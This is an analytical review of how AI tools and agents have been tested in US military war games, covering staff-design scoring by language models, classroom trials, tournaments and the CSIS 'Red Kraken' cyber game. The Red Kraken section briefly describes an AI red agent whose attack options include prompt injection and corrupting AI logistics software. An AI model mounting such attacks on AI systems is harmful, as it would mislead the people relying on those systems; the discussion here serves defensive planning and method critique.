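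Jensen and Strohmeyer assessed the designs against three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, typically of Taiwan; a "joint firepower strike" on targets such as command centres and supply hubs; and an amphibious landing.

### Scores without players

Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts into Scale AI's Donovan platform and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same series of prompts. They describe this work as several war games, but neither people nor AI agents played one. They asked each model to explain a sociologist's ideas, imagine a staff based on them, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would perform in each campaign. The models also scored the staff designs. Each design received 90 scores, or ten per model per campaign if the researchers divided them evenly.

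In three workshops in winter 2024, groups of about ten experienced officers discussed what the models had written. The officers' views shaped the written assessments, but the scores came from the models, and nobody scored a conventional staff.

| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
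| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff came first overall because, in the models' answers, it adjusted quickly to a blockade and left China no single set of headquarters to destroy. The Relational Staff scored highest in the landing, where the answers emphasised coordination between different kinds of forces. Jensen and Strohmeyer's main finding, that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all models and scenarios, is therefore wrong for one of the three campaigns. The table also gives the Adaptive Staff an overall average of 4.39, but its scores for the three campaigns average 4.23. The averages in the other two columns are correct. At 4.23 the Adaptive Staff would still lead the Relational Staff, but by 0.33 points instead of 0.49.

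CSIS found the differences statistically significant in an analysis that treats the 90 scores as separate observations. But asking one model the same question ten times mostly measures how consistently it answers. The three campaigns are a better unit to compare, and the Adaptive Staff won two of them. If the winner of each campaign were random, some design would win at least two of them 78 percent of the time.

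The method is also partly circular, because the models scored designs they had helped to invent. The prompts specified staffs suited to "agentic warfare", which Jensen and Strohmeyer define in terms of faster decisions and outpacing the enemy, so a design called "Adaptive", with feedback loops as its main feature, was likely to do well. An easy precaution would have been to call the designs A, B and C and have different models score them.

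Using AI as a grader can be reasonable. *SALUTE* (2026), a test of language models on defence subjects, compared an AI judge with two people who had defence experience. Across 100 questions, the correlation between the AI's ranking of the answers and theirs was about 0.8. In *WARBENCH* (2026), AI judges with a checklist written by experts matched human experts on 89 percent of legal judgements across 27 cases, but they were much less reliable without one. The judges in both tests graded existing answers, whereas CSIS's models predicted how organisations that nobody had built would perform, so there was no correct answer to check those predictions against.

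Jensen and Strohmeyer also claim that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations". Their study contains no evidence for this, since no legacy organisation took part and no staff's planning was timed.

Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells such systems. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, where he used to run the Global Information Dominance Experiments, paid for the study. One of the study's recommendations is a follow-on to those experiments. These ties are a good reason for someone else to test the ranking, though they don't make it wrong. Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative," and their most important recommendation is several years of experiments with competing staff designs, which would supply the evidence their study lacks.

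### An AI adviser at the Army War College

Officers at the Army War College have used Donovan in actual games, with less encouraging results. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report three weaknesses from a week-long classified game in May 2025. Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them, couldn't reason reliably about geography, and didn't retain information from earlier rounds unless someone managed its memory. The experiment series Strohmeyer once ran paid for the licences but couldn't fund improvements, so the problems remained.

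Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two events in July 2025. On July 18, a team in a game about the Pacific could consult Donovan, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked it for a solution almost as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

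They see two familiar biases: *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to the first idea they hear, and *automation bias*, in which they trust a machine over their own judgement. The player's remark is good evidence of automation bias. Anchoring is harder to blame on AI, because a colonel can anchor a team too. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) opens with an invented colonel who draws his plan on a whiteboard and won't look at the major's figures. To find out whether AI or a person is the worse anchor, the organisers would need to watch teams without Donovan receive an equally flawed plan from a person.

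In the other event, on July 1, Army strategists in training wrote policy proposals in response to a fictional Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. But the students never considered Taiwan, and the AI's output didn't mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can extend patterns from past data but cannot do what they call *abductive* reasoning, which is reaching an explanation that nothing in the data suggests.

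This is a lot to conclude from one omission. The students also missed Taiwan, and the experienced facilitator who noticed had seen other classes do the same since Taiwan faded from the news. GPT-4o's training data certainly contained a great deal about Taiwan, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the omission. A simple test would have been to ask it what the proposals had left out. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence of what later models can do.

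Wilcox and Metcalf's broader argument doesn't depend on this example. US Army doctrine distinguishes the *science of control*, which includes procedures, communications and information systems, from the *art of command*, which includes judgement, leadership and knowing what one's own troops can bear. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI can help with the science but doubt that it suits the art, because commanders face situations without precedent and must answer for the violence they order. They also fear that officers who leave too much thinking to AI will lose the ability to do it themselves. They therefore reject the case for reorganising staffs around AI agents in the near term.

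Better models would weaken the argument about unprecedented situations but not the one about responsibility. A trial could measure the feared loss of skill, but neither of these events did, and Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal.

### Nine turns in three hours

A trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College on November 12, 2025, showed that some of Donovan's weaknesses have practical remedies. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal by two instructors and four students who helped build the system, describes how 32 officers used an AI agent to adjudicate a Pacific campaign. The builders divided the map into a labelled grid to help the agent with geography. They also gave the agent tables of missile hit probabilities, a fixed format for orders and a prompt that restored the context when its memory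 filled up.

Each turn, the officers entered their units' tasks and locations. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers discussed this for 60 to 90 seconds and corrected it where necessary. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two.

The gain in speed is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The builders estimate that play was five times as fast, comparing the nine turns with what other groups completed in the same three hours. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) gives the same factor but compares the nine turns with about two per exercise day in games with dice. The nine turns are also the total for two groups of 16. If the groups played separately, each completed four or five. Turns took 15 to 25 minutes, which suggests that the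 groups played together, and in that case a fair comparison would need a manual team of 32.

The builders also report that officers with AI identified 40 percent more risks and possible branches of the plan. They give no counts, and a group that plays more turns has more chances to find risks. A group that found 40 percent more risks in nine turns than another found in two would have found less than a third as many per turn, perhaps just because the same risks kept coming up.

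In the sixth turn, the agent pointed out a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed, which is the kind of help a staff would want. But the agent was also the adjudicator, so it had been deciding how much fuel the force had used. Someone would have had to calculate the fuel independently to know whether the agent had found a real flaw in the plan or made a mistake in its own bookkeeping.

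The officers raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated the enemy's missile salvoes, and they corrected optimistic estimates of losses. Earlier versions had favoured the American side to an unacceptable degree. The builders don't report how many errors the officers found, and nobody counted the ones they missed. Reading 1,000 words carefully takes about four minutes, so a 90-second discussion can't have covered everything unless the officers had read the results beforehand or divided them up. Senior observers thought the final plans were comparable to those of an experienced headquarters, but the builders don't mention blind grading.

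An earlier two-week trial at the same college used AI in place of a higher headquarters. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), the instructor Thad Weist describes 61 students who played a division staff. One medical officer with little experience of targeting ran the corps headquarters above them, while AI wrote intelligence updates and damage reports. Intelligence summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages, grew to an average of 20. The organisers fed the AI's earlier summaries back into it, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead.

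This is useful for training because students get a lively opponent and a busy headquarters without dozens of extra staff. But the AI had written much of what the enemy was doing, so this isn't evidence that AI can predict an enemy. Weist himself warns of "voluminous but shallow" products, and of officers accepting them uncritically when short of time.

### Marine Corps classrooms

MCU's trials began with Hermes, the experimental language model described in Jensen and Tadross's 2023 article. Volunteers from Scale AI adapted a planning exercise at the School of Advanced Warfighting and gave Hermes doctrine, public intelligence and academic work on deterrence to draw on. Students used it to ask about economic links, elections and the enemy's methods, such as how a country uses diesel submarines. The team logged the questions and talked to the students informally. Jensen and Tadross found Hermes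 outstanding on doctrine, but noted that language models tend to make mistakes with distances and counting. Wilcox and Pfaff found similar weaknesses two years later.

DefenseScoop's *How Marine Corps University is experimenting with generative AI in simulations* (2023) describes a trial that Kevin Williamson, a war gaming specialist at Marine Corps University, was preparing in June 2023. He had asked experts to plan an air strike in a simple scenario and was about to have a language model plan the same strike. This could have allowed a real comparison, but he had no results to report at the time.

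The most informative of MCU's trials took place at its Command and Staff College in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that a few students had access to a language model in four of the year's five planning exercises. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that students used it most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers, perhaps because they became more skilled or because students who got poor answers gave up.

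The Marine Corps War College was testing AI for intelligence support, courses of action and prediction in war games by November 2025. *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* quotes only two people, both from technology companies. One says that AI-based training halved failure rates in a course, but the course was for a different Navy Department client.

| Trial | What the organisers recorded | Kind of evidence |
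|---|---|---|
| Hermes, 2023 | Students' questions and informal conversations | Mostly impressions |
| Strike planning, 2023 | Experts' plans, with the AI's still to come | No result reported |
| Command and Staff College, 2024–25 | Usage rates and surveys | Measurements of use, opinions about quality |
| War College, 2025 | No figures reported | Company representatives' impressions |

None of these trials measured whether AI improved a plan. Chapa and Cantu did find that students were keenest to use the tool outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, wanted it when he had to plan supplies. Williamson had the same use in mind for an infantry officer in charge of an air campaign, and Weist praises AI for helping the medical officer. Any later trial should examine this pattern, because people working outside their field gain the most from a competent draft but are the least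 able to notice when a draft is wrong.

### What a fair comparison needs

The US Air Force has come closer to such a trial in a series of experiments called DASH, in which people and AI tools draft courses of action for problems such as striking a set of targets with the aircraft available. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that the AI was about 400 times faster, but that some of its plans wouldn't work. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before adjustment. At that rate, someone would have to weed out 1,800 invalid solutions from every 6,000.

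In the third experiment, according to the U.S. Air Force, people typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took less than a minute and reached 97 percent. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one tool made fewer errors than the people did. An error rate is much stronger evidence than praise from observers. However, the comparison is between the best tool and ordinary human performance, on narrow problems with answers that experts can check. The validity of a plan for a whole campaign is harder to judge.

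Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls for similar comparisons throughout the US military. Every major war game that uses AI would compare staffs with and without it, and record their speed, the quality of their plans, the risks they identified and their performance under pressure. The company, which employs Strohmeyer, says that senior leaders currently lack "credible proof" of which tools help. That is hard to reconcile with his report's claim that smaller staffs consistently did better.

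A fair trial would give every staff the same problem, time and number of officers, and assign the AI at random. Staffs without AI should also get extra practice with their own methods while the others learn the software. To test CSIS's designs, the organisers would need a conventional staff with AI as well as one without. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an Adaptive Staff did better because of its structure or because it had AI agents.

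Graders then have to score the staffs' plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Even with the names removed, AI use could be obvious if it turns three pages into 20, so every staff should use the same template and page limit. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning by language models, sensibly gives no credit for fluent writing and weights errors by severity. A division left without fuel should count for more than a missing paragraph number, and one fatal error should be able to fail an otherwise excellent plan.

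The key measure is the error rate of the finished plans, which depends on both the tool and the people checking it. If one AI draft in ten contains a fatal flaw and the staff catches four out of five of them, 2 percent of the final plans will be fatally flawed. If a better tool halves the share of flawed drafts, but the officers come to trust it and catch only two in five, the figure rises to 3 percent. Organisers can measure the catch rate by planting known faults, such as a plan that needs more ships than the force has. They also need a separate adjudicator so that the AI doesn't judge its own work.

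Each staff counts as one observation, like the teams in the nuclear hacking experiment. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation with 80 percent power would therefore take about 64 staffs with AI and 64 without, or 2,048 officers at 16 per staff. A *paired trial*, in which each staff plans once with AI and once without, would need only about 27 staffs, or 432 officers, if a staff's two scores have a correlation of 0.6.

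Comparing each staff's work with and without AI requires two problems of similar difficulty, because a staff can't plan the same campaign afresh twice. Half the staffs should use AI in the first round and half in the second, and the order of the problems should also vary, so that practice doesn't favour either method. Officers who use AI first may still carry habits into the round without it. But this design suits a military school, where it would be hard to justify denying half the class a tool that everyone is supposed to learn.

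At the end of each round, the organisers could also take the software away and ask the officers to explain and change their plan. Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to own their plans, and Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to attack the networks on which AI agents depend. Even if its plan looked good, a staff that couldn't adjust it without the AI would have a serious problem in either case.

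## Tournaments and machine adversaries

A paired trial of AI in military staffs would need about 432 officers, which is more than most organisers can gather. The Marine Corps University (MCU) runs online war game tournaments with room for more than twice that many. All players face the same problems under the same rules, and the software can record every order they give. Researchers at MCU have hoped for years to use such records to build AI, including AI that plays the enemy.

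### Athena

Jensen, Cuomo and Whyte (2018), in *Wargaming with Athena*, argued that the US military couldn't build good AI tools for commanders because it had too little data on how its officers make decisions. Large exercises produce some data, but rarely in a form that software can learn from. Commercial war games could provide usable data because they are easy to play and put every player in the same structured world.

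Athena was their name for a platform built around such games. An officer might log on to plan a helicopter assault while a voice assistant answered questions about doctrine and suggested historical examples. The software would record the plan and the battle, rate the officer's use of cover and overlapping fields of fire, and compare the result with those of the best players.

Jensen and colleagues planned more ambitious uses for the accumulated records. Developers could give players a new AI tool for managing supplies and see whether they did better. The records could also help build an automated red player. With enough data, Athena could eventually fight battles by itself and propose new tactics, which thousands of people would then test in tournaments.

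Jensen's team at MCU held several tournaments to find the best commercial games. He and Tim Barrick wrote scenarios with a modern Russian force for one of these games, Sea Dragon 3.0. As of 2018, the next step was to capture the data and organise it for AI.

Athena doesn't seem to have got much further. Jensen (2019) still called it a "vision" in *Welcome to Fight Club*. He returned to the idea in May 2025 in Modern War Institute's *Make Them Fight*, urging the Pentagon to make generals compete in war games and to use the records to train AI agents, including "enemy emulators". He presented this as something the military had yet to build, and didn't mention Athena. His 2026 article about classrooms as battle labs recalls several earlier MCU projects, but not Athena.

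Other Marine Corps projects have ended in a similar way. In *Promise Unfulfilled*, Bae and Brown (2021) trace a century of the service's educational war games and find that most depended on a few enthusiasts. In 1997, two Marines turned the video game Doom II into a training game called Marine Doom, which was immediately popular. In 2004, the service's professional magazine came with free copies of another adapted game, Close Combat Marine. Neither lasted, partly because the service was occupied with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Jensen says the more recent gaming movement failed to change the military because nobody required senior leaders to play.

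Even if Athena had been well funded, its records would have come from American officers, some of them playing Russia. An AI red player trained on those records would have fought the way Americans think Russians fight. It would have been useful for studying American habits, but much less useful for preparing officers to face a real Russian commander.

### Fight Club and the Commandant's Cup

Fight Club was originally the name of a series of games, begun in 2015, in which students at MCU's Command and Staff College played against each other to try out new ideas. A team might attempt an amphibious assault with current equipment and then repeat it with drone swarms. Jensen compares this to an experiment with control and treatment groups. The comparison is fair for games in which a second group played with the new equipment, but not for those in which the same team tried again.

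A related volunteer club began meeting weekly at Quantico in November 2018, starting with AI and drone swarms. Jensen (2019) reports in *TECOM Warfighting Club* that the club's early games showed the importance of deception and of hiding from enemy sensors. The members had programmed what they assumed about AI into the simulation, so the games couldn't test those assumptions.

Fight Club is now MCU's extracurricular programme of online tournaments. Participants can use their own computers to play on the university's Wargaming Cloud, which offers games about periods from the Napoleonic Wars to the near future. The vendor of Company Commander, one of these games, advertises feedback based on more than 100,000 data points per scenario. If MCU keeps this information, it may already have much of the data that Athena was supposed to collect.

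The best-known tournament is the annual Commandant's Cup. Marine Corps University has capped the 2026–27 edition at 1,000 players. It has four qualifying rounds between September and March, each with a different game. The first round pairs players at random. After that, the organisers use the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar results. The best players then form teams with others from the same part of the military for the finals in Washington in April 2027.

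Far fewer people may play in MCU's tournaments than the limits allow. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Top Tactics 25 Wargaming Tournament* had room for 2,000 people in 2025. But *III MSB Marine Brings Home Wargaming Award*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a qualifying competition with only 55 two-person teams.

### What the records can show

In each qualifying round of the Cup, two players fight the same scenario in two games at once, each playing Blue in one and Red in the other. This makes the contest fairer and allows analysts to separate the players' skill from the scenario's bias in the records. Suppose the scenario favours Blue by 10 points and one player is 6 points better than the other. The better player wins by 16 as Blue and loses by 4 as Red. Averaging that player's results gives the difference in skill, (16 − 4) / 2 = 6. Averaging Blue's results gives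 Blue's advantage, (16 + 4) / 2 = 10.

MCU could use this design for an experiment by giving Blue an AI-controlled drone swarm in a random half of the matches and measuring how much Blue's advantage changed. Differences in skill would largely cancel out because the players swap sides. A full field of 1,000 players, or 500 pairs, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. CSIS's experiment on a rival's AI, with 29 players, could reliably detect only a shift about four times as large. MCU's published rules describe a contest but no such experiment.

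As in the missile example, Blue's extra points would mostly reflect the designers' numbers, so how people used the swarm would be more useful evidence. A large group of players will try things a planning staff might not. Bae and Brown give an example from the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Marine lieutenant used a commercial board game to rehearse an attack on a triangular Iraqi strongpoint. Most of the officers followed doctrine, attacked the broad side with a whole company and lost. One captain sent platoons forward in turn, under cover of smoke and mortar fire, and won. Marines later found these rehearsals invaluable in the few places where infantry took such positions.

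Tournaments are less reliable for identifying the best officers, although this is one of the Cup's aims. If every match had a winner, about 60 of 1,000 players would still be unbeaten after four rounds. A player with a 60 percent chance of winning each match would win all four 13 percent of the time, and a player with a 50 percent chance would do so 6 percent of the time. The real gap would be smaller, because the Swiss system gives winners harder opponents.

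The players also choose to enter, so they probably like war games more than the average officer does, and may be better at them. Students at military schools get priority, and those taking MCU's distance courses earn extra credit. Players who take their turns too slowly risk forfeiting the match. If the members of an infantry unit forfeit a quarter of their matches because of field exercises and win half of the rest, they win only 37.5 percent overall. A comparison between their record and a school's would partly reflect how much free time each group had.

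A match has 10 to 20 turns and takes three or four hours in total. Each turn takes roughly 10 to 25 minutes, and players normally have a day or two to complete it. Researchers may therefore learn a lot from the records about how officers plan when they have time, but little about how they decide under pressure.

Frequent players also learn to exploit flaws in the software. They may discover that units reload faster than they would in reality, or that missiles rarely miss in bad weather. Using these flaws improves their scores, but the same tactics would be dangerous in a real battle, and an AI that learned from their games would copy them. The Cup limits this problem by using four different games, since a trick that works in one probably won't work in the others. Researchers could also check a suspicious tactic by having people try it in a game with different rules.

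Jensen's 2025 proposal for generals would reduce self-selection, because everyone would have to play. But he also wants the results to affect promotions and command appointments. That would give ambitious officers a strong reason to study the software's weaknesses, which would make the scores a worse measure of judgement.

### An opponent that calculates

In MCU's newest tournament, people play against an AI system from the developer Strategy Robot. They use Command Professional Edition, a detailed simulation of modern warfare, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply until November 14, 2026. Play was due to run from December 1, 2026, to April 1, 2027, and no results had appeared by December 5.

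The Marine Corps announcement calls Mindgame a step towards integrating "Super Intelligence" into war games. The term is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so it doesn't indicate how good the opponent is. According to the announcement, Mindgame uses game theory to generate and evaluate courses of action, and adapts as the game unfolds.

The supply ship in the invented island crisis shows how this computer opponent differs from others. The ship can take the direct route or the northern one, and Red's aircraft can search only one of them. Suppose the ship always gets through if Red searches the other route, but if Red searches the route the ship takes, it gets through 20 percent of the time on the direct route and 60 percent on the northern one.

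A *scripted opponent* might have the rule "always search the north". Players would notice this after a few games and take the direct route every time. The designer could add more rules, but patient players would eventually learn those too.

*Game-theoretic search* looks for a strategy that does well even against the other side's best reply and leaves no pattern to exploit. A Blue player who always goes north can expect Red to search there, and gets through 60 percent of the time. If Blue instead takes the direct route at random one time in three, the ship gets through 73 percent of the time wherever Red searches. By the same calculation, Red should search the direct route one time in three.

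A campaign with carriers and drone swarms has far too many possible moves for a program to examine them all, so search programs usually look a limited number of moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and spend most of their time on the promising options.

A language model writes a plausible plan based on what it has learned from text about how people tend to act in situations like this one. It may give an excellent explanation for going north without having calculated the odds. Newer models can compare options at length or write a program to do the calculation, so the difference between them and search programs is shrinking. Language models also have an advantage in games with few formal rules because they can respond to an unexpected offer of talks, while a search program can consider only the moves its software recognises.

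A program can be a strong opponent in a war game without being a realistic one. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, an article about playing the adversary in war games, stresses that the role requires an excellent working knowledge of how potential enemies fight, but a search program needs only the rules and a definition of winning. If the simulation makes it too easy for a cheap drone to find a carrier, the program will probably build its campaign around that error, whether or not a Chinese admiral would. It may be even better than experienced players at finding the software's mistakes.

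When the results come, a high win rate for the AI will be hard to interpret by itself. If the AI can direct hundreds of drones at once while a person has to click on each one, it may win by handling its forces faster rather than by planning better. MCU could check this by limiting how many orders the AI can give per minute and having people play each other in the same scenarios.

The players will also have a language model that discusses their games with them and suggests how to improve. But MCU has promised this tool to all of them, so there will be no control group to show whether it helps.

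### Red Kraken

On July 21, 2026, an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing in a CSIS game, while members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China played Washington. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names three Republicans and two Democrats among the players and reports that staff members also took part. Reporters had to leave before play began, so the main source on the moves is CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an article by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, who runs CSIS's programme on intelligence and technology.

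The scenario begins in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively cuts Taiwan off. US intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need to deploy. Beijing wants to delay that deployment and put the US government under pressure at home.

CSIS trained the AI agent Red Kraken on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It also drew on studies of cyber strategy, including CSIS's own, and on a second agent that predicted American moves.

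In each move, both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, systems for tracking ships, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were ways to attack through data and AI:

- stealing login credentials
- spreading misinformation
- manipulating sensors
- interfering with the software that plans shipments
- *prompt injection*, which means tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions

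A side needed three more tokens than its opponent on a target to win there. Jensen and Harding describe three moves:

| Move | US defence | Red Kraken's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divided between transport and AI systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports, which suffered three to five days of disruption |
| 2 | Major transport hubs protected, key commercial services exposed | Ports again, plus logistics software and the IT services that link shippers, carriers, terminals and government |
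| 3 | Still spread over many targets | Undefended AI logistics software, including the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo |

Jensen and Harding conclude that Beijing could slow an American deployment without doing much permanent damage. A few days' delay at a port can disrupt trucks, trains and warehouses, and leaders may spend those days working out whether China is sending a signal or starting a war. In the third move, the agent went further and corrupted the information people use to make decisions.

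They recommend using secure backups and manual procedures to protect the commercial software and contractors that military transport depends on, as well as the ports. They also want Congress to fund more games with AI adversaries and to test draft laws against a "capable red agent".

The advice about contractors is sensible, but the best evidence for it comes from outside the game. Jensen and Harding cite a 2025 Microsoft report that Chinese hackers known as Silk Typhoon had tried to get into IT suppliers to reach their customers. They also note that the attack on the ports resembles the work of Volt Typhoon, another group linked to the Chinese government. CSIS trained the agent on past Chinese operations, so these resemblances show that it learned from its material but don't independently confirm what China would do in 2027.

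CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) says the game was partly meant to examine what would happen if China had AI as capable as Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities. As with *Algorithmic Stability*, though, the published account describes only one level of rival capability, so the game can't show what difference such AI would make. For comparison, CSIS could have represented better hacking tools by letting China win a target with a lead of two tokens instead of three.

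The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes Michael McCaul, who led the participating members, as saying that the United States needs a decisive lead in AI and that Taiwan is "ill-prepared" for a cyber conflict. He may be right about both, but the game didn't vary the American lead, and the published moves concern attacks on American systems.

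### The advantage of moving second

Red Kraken's rules resemble the *Colonel Blotto game*, a classic problem in game theory. In that game, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. They normally choose at the same time, because a commander who sees the other's choice before choosing has an enormous advantage.

CSIS hasn't published the number of tokens, so suppose China has 15 and the United States has 20. The US team puts four tokens on each of five targets and leaves the other five open. If the Chinese team can see this, it puts three tokens on each open target and wins all five, but if it has to pick five targets at random, it wins 2.5 on average and has a 1 in 252 chance of winning all five.

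The first attacker would look far more skilful to an observer, even though it needs no knowledge of China and not much intelligence. A program whose only rule was to attack whatever is undefended would do just as well.

The order of moves also affects which defence is better. If the US team puts two tokens on each of the ten targets, the attacker needs five to win any of them, so 15 tokens win three. The table shows the most targets an attacker can expect to win, assuming that it knows the team's general approach even when it can't see where the tokens are:

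| How the US places 20 tokens | Attacker sees the layout | Attacker can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Four on each of five targets, chosen at random | 5 | 2.5 |
| Two on each of all ten | 3 | 3 |

A team should concentrate its defences if it can hide its layout and spread them out if it can't. Members of Congress could therefore draw opposite lessons about protecting the country depending on the rule about hiding, which they might not have noticed. These numbers are based on the assumption that all ten targets are equally valuable, which they surely aren't, since three lost days at the ports could matter more than a misinformation campaign.

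Spreading tokens out doesn't solve the problem either. To keep an attacker with 15 tokens from winning any target, the US team would need 13 on every target, or 130 in total. If Red Kraken could see the layout and had enough tokens to win an undefended target, it was almost certain to win at least one target.

It isn't certain what Red Kraken saw before it chose its moves. Jensen and Harding's wording suggests that it moved second. In the first move, the US team set up its defences and the agent attacked "in response". In the third, it "responded by attacking undefended" software. They also write that each defensive choice revealed American priorities and let the attacker move towards weak points. But they never state directly that the agent saw the current layout. A second agent also predicted American moves for it, which would hardly have been necessary if it could already see them.

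The agent may instead have had access only to the layouts from earlier moves. Those would still have helped, because the US team left commercial services exposed in the second move. An attacker expecting the same pattern in the third would have targeted logistics software even without seeing the current layout. The safest reading is that Red Kraken had access to at least the earlier layouts and quite possibly the current one.

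It is also unclear how freely the agent could choose its moves. Before play began, CSIS gave reporters a written summary of the scenario. Defense One's article draws on that summary and describes attacks with stolen credentials and misinformation, then a final scenario with a prompt injection. The summary may only have described the targets on the board. But if CSIS planned the last attack in advance, the third move is weaker evidence that the agent adapted.

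Letting the attacker look first is reasonable in a game about cyber operations. US officials believe that Volt Typhoon has spent years inside American networks, where it could learn which ones have poor protection. The game can therefore help players find gaps in their defences. It is much weaker support for Jensen and Harding's claim that the game "demonstrated how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing".

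CSIS could test that claim by showing the three American layouts it already has to Red Kraken again, to a program that always attacks the least defended targets, and to people who study the Chinese military. If the simple program won as many targets as Red Kraken, the agent's training would have added little to its score. The specialists' choices would show whether the agent picked targets for the reasons a Chinese planner might. CSIS could also run Red Kraken a hundred times on each layout, since an agent that attacked the ports in July might attack the railways on another try.

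There are specialists suited to playing China. In April 2023, experts from the Center for a New American Security played that role in a Taiwan game for the same House China committee (CNAS 2023). That game was also set in 2027, but its results aren't comparable because the two think tanks used different games.

### Russia in the Arctic

The National Security Institute at George Mason University has asked experts to judge how realistic an AI adversary was. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, describes a game from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. (In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), GPT-4 had played the American side and people had played China.)

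The crisis begins when Russia anchors a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. Both sides made their opening moves at the same time, then reacted to each other over four more turns. The NATO players had thirty minutes per turn to choose a response by majority. A supervisor checked the AI's decisions for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

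The institute used an ordinary commercial model with a long set of instructions. These gave weights to Russia's priorities and to institutions such as the defence ministry and the security services, and set a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model had to combine these factors into one national decision each turn.

The attachés gave feedback after the game, and four Russia specialists who hadn't played sent written assessments. Both groups recognised the AI's preference for pressure that Russia could deny. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding and began covert underwater operations. This divided the allies between those who wanted to keep pushing and those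 who feared losing the argument in public.

The specialists found that the AI played Russia too calmly. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader privately or reacted out of proportion. They described real Russian decision-making as more volatile and more sensitive to humiliation, and said Russia tends to risk confrontation in the belief that the West will back down. The AI's Russia also ran too smoothly, without the corruption, supply problems and bad information that hamper the real country.

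It also made factual mistakes. In the first turn, it offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. Later it declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. Its proposal for an environmental conference seemed to serve no Russian goal.

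ChatGPT 4.0 was already an old model in November 2025, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes about gas exports. The calmness is less likely to disappear with a better model, because the instructions caused some of it. Wolfe acknowledges that the escalation penalty encouraged caution and the instructions described Russia as a set of institutions and included no profile of Vladimir Putin's personality. The instructions also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which has a record of aggressive covert operations.

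A more serious criticism is that the AI seemed to increase the pressure whatever NATO did. If so, it behaved much like the scripted opponent it was supposed to improve on. Its instructions told it to adjust, for example by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a NATO attack, but the adjustments were too small to change its behaviour noticeably. The institute could measure how much NATO's moves affect the AI by replaying one turn many times, half with a conciliatory NATO move and half with an aggressive one, and comparing the AI's replies.

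The judges also wanted the AI to explain its choices. Wolfe suggests having it list the alternatives it rejected and its reasons. The list would help the organisers spot moves with no purpose, but the players shouldn't see it, since a real government rarely explains its intentions in a crisis. However, a language model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its choice.

The evidence for the AI's realism is only moderately strong. The judges knew they were assessing an AI, and Wolfe reports their opinions without ratings or counts. The claim that the AI created the same kind of dilemmas as a human red team would have was also not tested directly, because no human team played Russia. As with staff plans, it would be fairer to mix the AI's moves with moves by Russia specialists and have judges grade them blind.

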